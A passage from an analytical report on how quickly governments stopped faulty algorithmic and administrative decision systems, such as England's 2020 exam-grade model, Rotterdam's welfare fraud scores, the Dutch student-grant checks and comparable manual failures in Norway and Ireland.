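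Ofqual had expected the exception to raise grades. It decided not to lower everyone else's to compensate because it thought this would be unfair to pupils in large classes, but those pupils still fell behind pupils in small classes.

### What Ofqual's checks had found

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade and 3.5 per cent by two or more, and raised 2.2 per cent. Earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' predictions were too high, so many of the lowered grades were too high as well. But the model could not predict which pupils would have underperformed in their exams.

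In April and May, Ofqual had tested several models by using them to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model it chose came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 per cent of pupils, excluding those at schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual considered this about as reliable as ordinary exam marking.

The test made the model look more accurate than it was. Ofqual counted an error of one grade as a success, though an applicant can lose a university place over one grade. It also assumed that teachers ranked their pupils perfectly, because nobody had collected rankings in 2019. Ofqual checked for bias by sex, ethnicity and deprivation and found hardly any. The formula was most likely to be wrong for pupils who were much stronger than their school's past pupils, but Ofqual did not report a separate check on them.

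### Warnings from outside

In the spring, the professional body for statisticians offered to help with the model but would not accept the non-disclosure agreement Ofqual wanted. The first clear warning was the Education Committee's *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), a report by MPs published on 11 July. According to Schools Week's *Grading system risks ‘inaccuracy and bias’ against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn*, the MPs wanted Ofqual to reveal immediately how it would adjust the grades. The magazine had also reported that recently improved schools would get no credit for their improvement.

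Four days later, Ofqual would not commit to publishing the model before results day, according to Tes' *Release of GCSE grading details may come after results* (2020). It released an outline on 21 July. In a letter to the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, Ofqual promised a full reply in September, when pupils would already have their grades. Ofqual published the full description of the model on results day.

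No other regulator intervened. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said its role did not include regulating how public bodies use models in their operations.

Scotland tried a similar approach first. It issued its results on 4 August, and after a week of protest its government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August. England still had two days to change course, but Williamson instead announced that pupils could appeal using a mock exam result. On 12 August Halfon (2020) warned of a possible "huge social injustice".

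| Date in 2020 | Event | Days from English results |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Williamson's direction to Ofqual | −135 |
| 11 July | MPs' report | −33 |
| 4 August | Scottish results | −9 |
| 11 August | Scottish reversal | −2 |
| 13 August | English A-level results | 0 |
| 15 August | Ofqual publishes rules for mock-exam appeals and suspends them within hours | 2 |
| 17 August | Ofqual drops the calculated grades | 4 |

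The authorities withdrew the grades four days after they first caused harm, but had received a clear warning 33 days before that harm began. They ignored it, much as Australian officials ignored the legal advice against Robodebt.

### From results to reversal

Students protested, and some threatened to go to court. Lord Falconer, a Labour peer and former minister, argued that the model broke the law that set up Ofqual. That law requires grades to reliably indicate what a student knows and can do. No judge ruled on the argument. On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the grading models used across the UK.

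Ofqual formally made the decision to withdraw the grades on 17 August, but it did so because of outside pressure. Only the public reaction had changed since results day; the model was the same, and Ofqual had known for months how it had scored in testing.

Students received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, so the few whom the model had marked up kept their higher grades, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The model had largely done what the education secretary had asked for, which was to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, nevertheless blamed a "mutant algorithm", as quoted in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023).

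### Why it was so quick

The students who were harmed all got their results on the same morning. Ofqual had told schools to keep the teachers' new grades secret, but university applicants already knew the grades their school had predicted on their application forms. They could compare those predictions with their results, and then compare notes with their friends. By contrast, helpline staff told sub-postmasters with Horizon shortfalls that nobody else was having trouble. In Michigan, the false accusations were spread over 22 months, so the victims had no single day on which they could notice one another.

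Newspapers cover A-level results every August, so reporters were ready. Every MP had constituents whose children had just received grades, and many of these families were better connected than the people accused through MiDAS or Robodebt. Scotland's reversal also made it hard for English ministers to claim that nothing could be done.

About 15,000 applicants had been rejected by their first-choice university on the calculated grades, and universities were filling their remaining places. A court ruling a year later would have been of little use to them. Officials could not wait for the anger to fade because each day made the damage harder to undo.

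Ministers also had a replacement ready. Schools had submitted more than five million grades and rankings in June, so the exam boards could issue the teachers' grades almost at once. Arkansas had no approved fallback process when a judge banned its home care formula. Withdrawing England's grades also didn't mean giving up forecast savings, as ending Robodebt would have.

These causes all occurred together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Comparing England with the rest of the UK helps little, because the other nations had the same conditions. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four nations used broadly similar methods, and the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* notes that the other regulators also had to abandon their models. Visible, simultaneous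 harm was probably the most important cause of the protests, while the deadline and the spare set of grades probably had the most effect on how fast officials could respond.

### What the reversal cost

The reversal brought back the grade inflation that the model was supposed to prevent. The share of A-level entries awarded an A or A* rose from 27.6 per cent under the calculated grades to at least 37.7 per cent under the teachers' grades, an increase of about 72,500 top grades. This made an A much easier to get in 2020 than it had been for students who sat the 2019 exams.

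The inflation was also uneven. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes the teachers' grades as each school's best judgement of what a pupil would have achieved. Ofqual had no time to train schools to judge by a common standard. A pupil whose teachers graded strictly could therefore get a lower grade than an equally good pupil whose teachers graded generously, and the reversal removed the adjustment meant to correct this.

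Universities had made offers assuming that some applicants would miss their grades. Many applicants they had just rejected now qualified, and most of them wanted places at the more selective universities, which did not have enough room.

The decision also disrupted BTECs, which are mostly vocational courses. On 19 August, the exam board Pearson withdrew BTEC results the day before they were due. It had to regrade them so that BTEC students would not lose out to those with inflated A-level and GCSE grades. The reversal came quickly enough for Ofqual to give about 951,000 GCSE pupils their teachers' grades on 20 August, before they had seen any others.

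Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The Office for Statistics Regulation later expressed concern, in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a similar backlash.

Some of these problems came from stopping so late. In July, Ofqual could still have kept the adjustment for most pupils and given schools a way to put forward exceptional pupils, such as the girl with the missing A*. By 17 August there was no time to look at individual cases, so officials replaced the calculated grades wholesale.

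## Risk scores dropped after reporters examined them

Students in England could check their calculated grades against their teachers' predictions, but people flagged by a risk score may never learn that they were scored. In several recent cases, reporters found evidence that individuals could not have gathered themselves, and the agencies dropped their systems, though not always because of the reporting.

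### How reporters test a score they cannot see

Most investigations start with a freedom of information request. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare fraud models. A list of variables can show that a model uses sex or language, but not how much difference they make. If reporters get the trained model itself, they can invent a person, change one fact and see how the score changes. Sometimes no evaluation exists. France's social security agency, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

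Reporters can compare error rates if they can get people's scores and find out what those people later did. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the best-known example, the American newsroom ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk.

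Error rates can be hard to interpret when one group breaks the rules more often than another. In this invented example, a fraud model scores two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 180 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who broke the rules | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 26% | 7% |

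An honest person in group A is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group. The agency could still call the model fair, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Where officials had looked could also have skewed the figures of 300 and 100, as in the Dutch neighbourhood projects.

### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

About 30,000 people receive welfare benefits from the Dutch city of Rotterdam. From 2017 (or 2018, according to Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the city used a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to give each of them a fraud risk score between 0 and 1. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

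The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. It used 315 facts and opinions about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance, and ran them through 500 decision trees. Each tree contained up to nine questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reproduces a story that Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published in March 2023. In it, Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient, enters her details into a reconstruction of the model. An average person starts at 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raises her score to 0.4174, and 20 years at the same address lowers it to 0.3891. After she adds her sex, her adult son, her divorce and other details, her score is 0.643, which counts as high risk. The real model selected her for a check in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent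 her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and the city took more than five months to clear her.

The reporters needed nearly two years to get what they wanted. Rotterdam released the code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each variable instead. But the file containing the charts also held the training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. They decided to keep it until they had published.

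They then ran two kinds of test. The simpler one compared the scores of the actual men and women in the data. A gap between them might have another cause, such as women being younger on average. For the second test, the reporters made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. They counted a score as high risk if it would have been in the top tenth of the original data.

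| Change made to everyone in the data | Chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as high |
| Poor Dutch instead of good Dutch | 2.22 times as high |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 times as high |

The two tests could produce quite different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the full data. When the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits parents tend to share, such as a past relationship.

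The training data were also poor. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other variable, and younger people received higher risk scores.

Rotterdam's own evaluation had found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of checks that find a violation, 100 checks would find about 32 violations instead of 21, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing", a harsher assessment than the city's.

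Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. They showed that the model scored otherwise identical people differently because of their sex or how well they spoke Dutch, but they did not show that it was wrong more often about women or migrants. Some of the people they invented for the tests were unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a small child. They repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results, and the city accepted their overall findings of bias.

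The model selected at most a third of the people Rotterdam investigated. The city investigated Oran, a man with several health problems, in 2018 as part of a check on single men, so switching off the model would not have helped him. It wanted to withhold €6,000 from his benefits over a loan from a relative, and it took him until June 2021 to clear his name.

### Who stopped the Rotterdam model

The city had suspended the model in mid-2021, about 20 months before the story appeared. That April the city's public auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had reported in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their selection, and that using low literacy as a variable might bias the results. The city also had not evaluated whether its algorithms did better than older methods. Within days the trade union FNV and the civil rights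 group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop the profiling until it was clear whether the city could do it lawfully.

Rotterdam gave the reporters a different explanation, saying it had changed the variables four times and suspended the model after its own assessments found bias it could not remove. But it also confirmed that it had never used the bias test written into the model's code. It may have run other tests, but the auditor's report is the better-documented cause of the suspension. National newspapers covered that report, so the press may have helped. The city stopped using the model in 2021, however, so the reporters' 2023 investigation cannot have been the cause. By then the city was choosing people at random while it worked on a new model.

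### Oregon's child-welfare screening tool

When someone in the US state of Oregon reports suspected child abuse to the state's hotline, a screener decides whether to send a social worker. From December 2018, a machine learning tool helped with this decision. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, the tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated how likely it was that a further report about the child would lead to an investigation within two years, and the other how likely the child was to be taken into care. Only 11 screeners had the tool at first, but about 90 per cent of screeners were trained and using it by July 2019.

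In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research on a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which had inspired Oregon's. In its early years the Pennsylvania tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for neglect investigations. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Oregon officials emailed staff on 19 May to say they would drop their own tool at the end of June. Oregon's tool had been in use for a little over three years when the April story appeared, and its use ended about two months later.

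The Pennsylvania findings did not show that Oregon's tool was biased. Oregon used only its own child-welfare data and had added a "fairness correction" to reduce racial differences in the tool's errors. The department said it was ending the tool to reduce disparities, but would not say what disparities it had found. Without a documented wrong decision, there is no date of first harm, so the lag can only run from the tool's first use.

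Officials had also been preparing a replacement. The Oregon Department of Human Services had worked since 2020 with the non-profit Evident Change on fixed criteria for screeners, according to the department's *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2023* (2023). Evident Change's manual, *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), is dated November 2021, five months before the story. Screeners began using the new criteria in August 2022.

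A department spokesman said the algorithm could not be used with the new process, which suggests that the department would have dropped it anyway. However, he also said the department had only recently decided to replace it completely. After the story, Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had again asked the department about racial bias. Press coverage may therefore have led the department to drop the tool entirely, or to do so a month or two sooner, but it probably did not start the process. Months earlier, the department had paused a second algorithm, which helped decide when foster children could return home, because the data were inadequate. No outside pressure is known to have caused that pause.

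### The Dutch student-grant checks

The strongest example of the press's power is a Dutch system that used no machine learning. Students in the Netherlands can get a grant for living away from their parents, and the education agency, DUO, looked for those who falsely claimed to have moved out. Fixed rules ranked students by age, type of course and the distance between their address and their parents'. Staff shortened the list, then visited the addresses, or questioned neighbours if a visit was impractical. Students who failed the check had to repay the grant and could be fined.

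The reporters examined court cases rather than risk scores. They approached 70 lawyers, and 32 of them shared information about 376 cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Overall, DUO was losing one in four court cases over alleged misuse of the grant. The lawyers' answers suggested that 97 per cent of the students in court had a migrant background, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2023), a letter from the education minister to the lower house of parliament.

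Most students never sued, and the lawyers chose whether to answer, so the figure of 97 per cent among students who went to court does not show how often DUO checked migrants. DUO could not confirm or refute the figure because it kept no data on migrant background. But the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, found it alarming enough that he did not wait for better evidence. DUO suspended its selection method on 21 June 2023, the day the reports came out, after using it for about 11 years, since 2012. Rijksoverheid's *Controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2023) records that only random checks continued.

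DUO had already asked the government's auditors to examine how the checks handled personal data. One official document dates the request to October 2021 and another to December 2022, but the auditors did not report until September 2023. The data protection authority opened its inquiry about two weeks after the press reports. The audit might eventually have led DUO to drop the risk scores, but nothing suggests that DUO was about to do so in June. Dijkgraaf asked outside researchers to find out why journalists had to tell his ministry about possible discrimination, especially after the childcare benefits scandal.

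Later findings supported the reporters. On 1 March 2024, Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination and told the Tweede Kamer that the ministry and DUO had not responded well enough to signs that the checks needed improvement. Computable reports that the data protection authority concluded that students with a non-European background scored higher on the criteria, and that DUO had no objective justification for using them.

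Redress went much further than in Michigan, where people generally had to show that the agency had wrongly accused them. According to a ministry note published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, a Dutch court annulled a decision against one student in October 2024 because DUO had obtained the evidence through discriminatory selection. The ministry then decided to repay everyone, including students who had lived with their parents. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* puts the cost at €61 million for just over 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each. According to a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, DUO was receiving claims for damages and working with the ministry on a new way to check the grant.

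### How much the press did

| System | In use before the main story | From story to stop | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | About 11 years | Same day | Privacy audit |
| Oregon screening | Just over 3 years | About 2 months | Replacement in preparation |
| Rotterdam welfare | About 4 years, then off | Stopped 20 months earlier | Auditor's report |

The reporters deserve most of the credit for ending the student-grant checks, some for Oregon's decision and little for Rotterdam's. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency also discontinued a fraud model after a 2024 press investigation, but regulators had begun examining the model before the agency dropped it, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of the press.

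Britain had a simpler case in 2025, when the tax authority suspended families' child benefit because faulty travel data suggested they had left the country. Local reporting and an official correction came within weeks. Families could prove the error without access to the software by showing where they lived.

Press reports alone often achieve much less. The Post Office went on prosecuting people for six years after *Computer Weekly* first reported on Horizon, and *Trouw* and RTL needed the help of persistent MPs to end the Dutch childcare rule. Rotterdam and DUO could give up their scores fairly easily because random selection was readily available as a replacement, and they could switch to it without admitting that any past penalty was wrong.

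Some systems survive exposure. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, 16 of the 40 campaigns they studied had not ended the system they targeted. One surviving system was Takaful, an algorithm Jordan uses to choose poor families for cash support. Allegheny County, whose tool was the main subject of the Associated Press story, called the researchers' findings "hypothetical" and pointed out that social workers could always override the score. The county kept its tool, while Oregon, which had a replacement almost ready, dropped the tool it had modelled on Allegheny's.

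## How long the delays were, and what they depended on

Allegheny County's tool has no end date, but twelve of the other systems described so far do. The last four systems in the table have no documented first wrong decision, so their brackets show when each came into use and how long it ran before it was stopped.

| System | First harm | First warning | Stop | Main redress | Months, harm to stop | Months, warning to stop | Who forced the stop |
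|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | 13 August 2020 | July 2020 | 17 August 2020 | August 2020 | 4 days | 37 days | Protesters |
| Michigan fraud findings | October 2013 | Spring 2015 | August 2015 | Refunds 2017, damages 2024 | 22 | About 4 | Agency, under pressure |
| Arkansas care hours | January 2016 | By November 2016 | May 2018 | A few people paid | 28 | 18 | State court |
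| Idaho care budgets | July 2011 | January 2012 | 2014 | Budgets restored 2014 | About 33 | About 27 | Federal court |
| Robodebt | April 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, more compensation from 2026 | 55 | About 60 | Claimants in court |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2009 | 2009 | October 2019 | From December 2019 | About 120 | About 120 | Press and MPs |
| Dutch student grants | 2012 | June 2023 | June 2023 | Agreed after October 2024 | About 132 | Same day | Press |
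| Horizon prosecutions | 1999 | 2004 | 2015 | Mostly from 2024 | About 192 | About 132 | Lawyers, after a review that MPs sought |
| Oregon screening | (December 2018) | None clear | June 2022 | None | (42) | – | Agency, perhaps hurried by the press |
| Rotterdam welfare | (2017) | April 2021 | Mid-2021 | None | (About 48) | About 2 | City auditor, probably |
| SyRI | (2015) | Before 2014 | February 2020 | None | (About 60) | Over 72 | Court |
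| UK visa tool | (2015) | June 2020 | August 2020 | None | (About 60) | About 2 | Claimants in court |

The student-grant row counts harm from the start of the checks, because the Dutch government later decided to repay everyone they had penalised.

For the first eight systems, the median time from first harm to stop is 44 months, halfway between Idaho and Robodebt. The times range from four days to 16 years. With so few cases, leaving out any one of them moves the median to either 33 or 55 months. The median also depends on what counts as a stop. If Michigan's seizures, Robodebt's outstanding demands and the Post Office's civil claims all count as continuing harm, the median rises to about 50 months and the longest delay to 20 years.

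Measured from the first warning, the median delay falls by roughly half, to between 22 and 23 months, and the range becomes zero to about 11 years. Most of that drop comes from cases in which the fault went unreported for a long time. For Robodebt and the exam grades, the delay is longer by this measure because the warning came before anyone was hurt. Michigan's figure of four months may be an underestimate, since one official testified that he had objected earlier. If he objected before the launch, the median is about 25 months.

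### What three surveys found

None of the larger collections of cases measures the time from first harm to stop. Redden and colleagues sorted their 61 cases of paused or cancelled systems by the stage each had reached. In 31 cases, agencies had put the system into use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development. Of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both.

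The most common factor in the 61 cases was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which appears in 31. Criticism from civil society appears in 26, critical media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19, including nine bans passed by city councils. These counts overlap, and they don't show which factor came first. For example, a reporter's questions may lead an agency to doubt its software.

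The case studies by Redden and colleagues give start and end years for 12 systems, and the median difference between them is four years. The shortest is one year, for a Danish child-welfare model, and the longest is 11, for PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used to predict crime. The median is close to the 44 months above, but it measures something different. Three of the 12, including the Danish model, were projects that the authorities decided not to pursue, so their figures mostly cover planning. Robodebt counts as three years because the survey dates it from the online version in 2016 and leaves out the pilot.

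Johnson and colleagues divided campaigns against algorithms into six phases. Somebody discovers the system or its harm, and critics then diagnose the problem, spread the news and argue with the system's owner. The owner or an authority decides what to do. If they decide to abandon the system, the last phase is its "death", when the owner winds it down and victims seek redress. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones, and the time between phases varied widely.

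Of the 40 campaigns, 24 ended with the owner abandoning the system, mostly by choice. Whenever a court or regulator had to enforce the law, ending the system took considerably longer, in some cases several years. Legal action also took a lot of work. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than US$40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to get a settlement.

Judges see mainly the cases in which a system's owner refused to give in at the first complaint, so the delays in court cases don't show that the courts caused them. The Home Office dropped its visa tool about two months after the legal claim against it, while the Dutch government defended SyRI for 22 months and lost. Legal claims led to both stops, and the main difference was how hard each government fought.

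The most recent of the three surveys is Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026). They searched a public database of 2,109 incidents involving AI and algorithms, in business as well as government. They kept the 143 entries in which the owner's recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal", then removed 52 that did not involve AI or in which the system had not really been abandoned. In 77 of the remaining 91, the owner had dropped the system after deployment.

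Chappidi and Singh coded the reasons for all 91 together, so the counts include 14 systems dropped earlier. A case can have several reasons.

| Reason for dropping the system | Cases out of 91 |
|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 |
| Feedback from users, experts, the press or the public | 45 or 48 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 |
| Technical trouble, mostly poor performance | 23 or 26 |
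| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 |

Where there are two numbers, the study's text and its summary table disagree. The differences are too small to change the order.

They also asked practitioners about projects their own organisations had abandoned, and got 12 cases from 28 usable replies. Respondents described another five systems that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. Technical problems were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in only one. Much of the contrast comes from where the researchers looked, because a database of incidents records systems that upset somebody, while a survey of engineers finds projects that never worked. Private projects may well also fail for different reasons from public ones.

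### The cases without an end date

None of these collections gives a reliable estimate of the typical delay, because researchers can measure how long a system lasted only after it has stopped. Suppose ten agencies each start using a faulty program in January 2015, and the faults last 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 25 years. The true median is 6.5 years. A researcher who collects the finished cases in January 2026 finds only the first six, with a median of 3.5 years.

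Statisticians call this problem censoring, and it can be partly corrected. If the researcher knows about the four programs still running, she can enter each as "at least 11 years". The two middle values are then 5 and 8, so she gets the right median without knowing how the last four will end. But she needs a list of all ten programs to do this, and few governments keep such a list. Incident databases can't replace it. Only about 4 per cent of the entries that Chappidi and Singh searched led to a recorded abandonment, but the database may not record what happened to the other 96 per cent, so they aren't necessarily still running.

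The focus on well-known systems skews the table towards long delays, since some of them are well known partly because they lasted so long. An error that lasts ten years harms more people, involves more lawyers and produces more documents than one that staff quietly fix. But the selection also favours places with active courts and journalists, where a failing system may end sooner than elsewhere.

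The estimate of 44 months could be too low or too high for government systems generally, and these cases don't show which. But delays of several years did happen in different countries and kinds of agency.

Some end dates are also less final than they look. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the owner had brought the system back, sometimes after a small change. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A survey taken between those two events would have counted the programme as ended. Similarly, a 2021 study of SyRI would have missed the neighbourhood projects that reporters uncovered in 2022.

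### What made some delays longer

The five usual explanations for the delays are how visible the harm was, how well the victims could fight back, how much the agency kept secret, how much money it expected to save, and how much other work depended on the system. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes statistically, especially since the causes tend to occur together. But it helps to split each delay into the time before the first warning and the time after it, because the causes that delay discovery may not be the ones that keep an agency from acting.

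The delays for the first eight systems total about 582 months. Harm continued after a documented warning for about 356 of those months, or 61 per cent. The share is 79 per cent without the student grants, for which no clear earlier warning has been found. Better detection alone would therefore have removed less than half of the total delay.

How easily victims could see the problem mattered most in the period before the first clear warning. Disabled people in Idaho saw their budgets fall and sued within about six months. Dutch students could not see the rules that had selected them, and 11 years passed before reporters compared their court cases. Sub-postmasters saw their own shortfalls immediately but didn't know that others had the same trouble, and the first clear warning came about five years after the roll-out. England's exam pupils had a great advantage because victims needed to see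 the pattern across cases, and the pupils could compare results within hours.

Once the agency knew about a failure, its visibility to the public made much less difference to how long the delay lasted. Newspapers ran many stories about Robodebt in December 2016, but the scheme continued for another 35 months.

Secrecy can prolong a failing system, partly by keeping the public from finding out about it. Police in Pittsburgh used a crime prediction program for over a year before the public knew about it, according to Johnson and colleagues. Missouri, by contrast, announced a formula for home care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the formula would affect them. In some cases with early notice, the owner abandoned the system before it could hurt anyone. Secrecy can also prolong a system after a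 warning, as when the people prosecuted by the Post Office did not know that Fujitsu kept a log of errors. But secrecy is a risky defence in court, and it contributed to the Dutch government's defeat in the SyRI case.

The victims' own wealth explains little of the difference in delays. Many sub-postmasters owned shops, yet they waited longest. The home care recipients in Idaho and Arkansas were poor, disabled or both, but they had free help from organisations that knew how to sue a state, and their lawyers stopped the cuts in under three years. Sub-postmasters had to wait until a commercial funder thought their case was worth backing. The exam pupils had influential parents, but there were also many of them and they faced a deadline, so their case is weak evidence about the effect of money alone.

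Expected savings could explain some of the long delays. Australia's government was counting on the money from Robodebt, and the Dutch tax authority had to recoup the cost of its extra checks. Michigan and Horizon do not fit this explanation. Fraud penalties brought Michigan's agency a great deal of money, yet it switched off the automatic findings after 22 months. The Post Office was not prosecuting people to meet a savings target, but admitting that the Horizon software was unreliable would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction. What an agency stands to lose by admitting the fault is probably a better guide to the length of the delay than its forecast savings, although it is harder to measure.

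Dependence on a system, which Johnson and colleagues call the "domino effect", can explain why an agency is slow to stop using it. A chatbot is easy to remove, but an agency that uses a formula to allocate care has to find another way to allocate it. Arkansas is the clearest example, because its federal funder had approved no other method. But dependence delays a stop only when the agency can't separate the harmful use from the necessary one. It can't explain the two longest-running pieces of software in the table, because their owners ended the harmful use and kept the software. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's figures, and Michigan ended the automatic findings made by MiDAS.

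The cases suggest that warnings came late mostly because the patterns of failure were hidden, and that much of the delay after a warning came from what officials stood to lose by admitting a mistake. Neither cause depends on a computer, so if the second explanation is right, officials working with paper forms and circulars should be just as slow to stop a failing scheme.

### Norway's travelling claimants

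The Venice Commission compared the Dutch childcare affair with one affair in Norway and one in Ireland. In those two, officials applied an unlawful rule entirely or largely by hand.

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which gives its residents most of the same rights to move around the single market. Under those rules, people could keep certain sickness benefits while visiting another member country. The Norwegian welfare agency, NAV, instead applied a national law that required them to stay in Norway unless they had permission to leave. It refused or reclaimed the benefits of people who had gone shopping in Sweden or visited family in Germany, and some of them went to prison for fraud. *On the Edge*, by Eriksen and Ikdahl, reports that wrong decisions affected at least 7,510 people and that there were at least 64 criminal convictions.

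The known length of the affair grew from seven years to 25 as investigators looked further back. Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years* counted from 2012, when a new European regulation took effect in Norway, and reported 2,400 victims. The Norwegian government's official inquiry report, *Blindsonen* ("The blind spot", 2020), concluded that the general right to free movement had protected travellers since 1994, so NAV had to review its older decisions too. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that the practice had been unlawful since 1994.

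NAV had also received warnings. In 2010 an insurance tribunal overturned its refusal to pay unemployment benefit to someone staying abroad. NAV's director asked the ministry whether a change of practice would affect other benefits, and named one that was later at the centre of the scandal. According to Eriksen and Ikdahl, the ministry seems to have considered only unemployment benefit. Soon afterwards, a person who had lost sick pay while in Spain took the case to the Court of Appeal, and NAV reversed its decision and paid. Human Services likewise reversed its decision on Masterton's robodebt after it was challenged in court. From mid-2017 the tribunal again ruled against NAV's interpretation of the rules, but the public did not hear of the error until late 2019. Øyvind Stiansen, a researcher quoted in the University of Oslo's *shadow effect of courts*, says these rulings gave NAV many chances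 to notice that something was wrong.

Talleraas (2019), in *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots*, studied NAV's caseworkers in 2015 and 2016 and heard that rules were being applied inconsistently. NAV obeyed European law in some cases and broke it in others. This is good evidence that people were making the decisions, since a program would have made the same mistake every time. Norway is still an imperfect comparison, however. Eriksen and Ikdahl think NAV's system of controls helped make the error so extensive, and if those controls relied on data matching, software may have widened it.

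### Ireland's care charges

Ireland's case is simpler and lasted longer. Under a 1970 law, medical card holders, who had "full eligibility", were entitled to a wide range of free health services. Regional health boards nevertheless charged many of them for long-term care in public institutions. According to the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Health & Children's *Interim Report on the Report on Certain Issues of Management and Administration* (2005), the reasoning was that it was fair for residents to contribute to their keep if they could afford to, as they would at home. The committee published the findings of John Travers, whom the health minister had asked to investigate.

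The High Court ruled on such charges in 1975, in the case of a patient, Maud McInerney. The health department sent the boards a circular about charging in August 1976, and the Supreme Court confirmed the ruling that December. The Irish Times' *Travers report* says that the department knew of legal concerns from the outset, and that in 30 years none of the legal opinions in its files supported the practice. The concerns came from outside lawyers, the boards' lawyers and the department's own.

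In 2001 the government extended full eligibility to everyone aged 70 or over, which made the charges even harder to defend. The department took about 28 years to ask the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, for advice, which it did on 27 October 2004. He advised that the practice was unsound, and the charges stopped that December, less than ten weeks after the request, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Care Denied*. A repayment scheme followed in 2006. The Irish Times' *Travers points finger at officials over care charges* reported that up to 300,000 people could have been affected, at a cost of up to €2 billion.

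### Longer delays, or more people per month?

Both affairs lasted longer than any system in the main table. They show that officials can ignore a legal problem for decades even when no software is involved. But two cases can't prove that manual errors last longer than automated ones, particularly as the Venice Commission chose them because they resembled another long failure.

The number of people harmed each month is more revealing. The figures below are averages, found by dividing the number of people wronged by how long the harm lasted. The counts are not all of the same kind. The Dutch figure, for instance, covers parents whom officials wrongly treated as fraudsters.

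| Case | Who or what mainly decided | People wronged | Months | People per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software | 433,000 | 55 | About 7,900 |
| Michigan | Software | 32,000 to 35,000 | 22 | About 1,500 |
| Ireland | Health boards | Up to 300,000 | About 340 | Up to 880 |
| Dutch childcare | Officials, partly guided by a score | 26,000 | About 120 | About 220 |
| Norway | Caseworkers | At least 7,510 | About 310 | About 24 |

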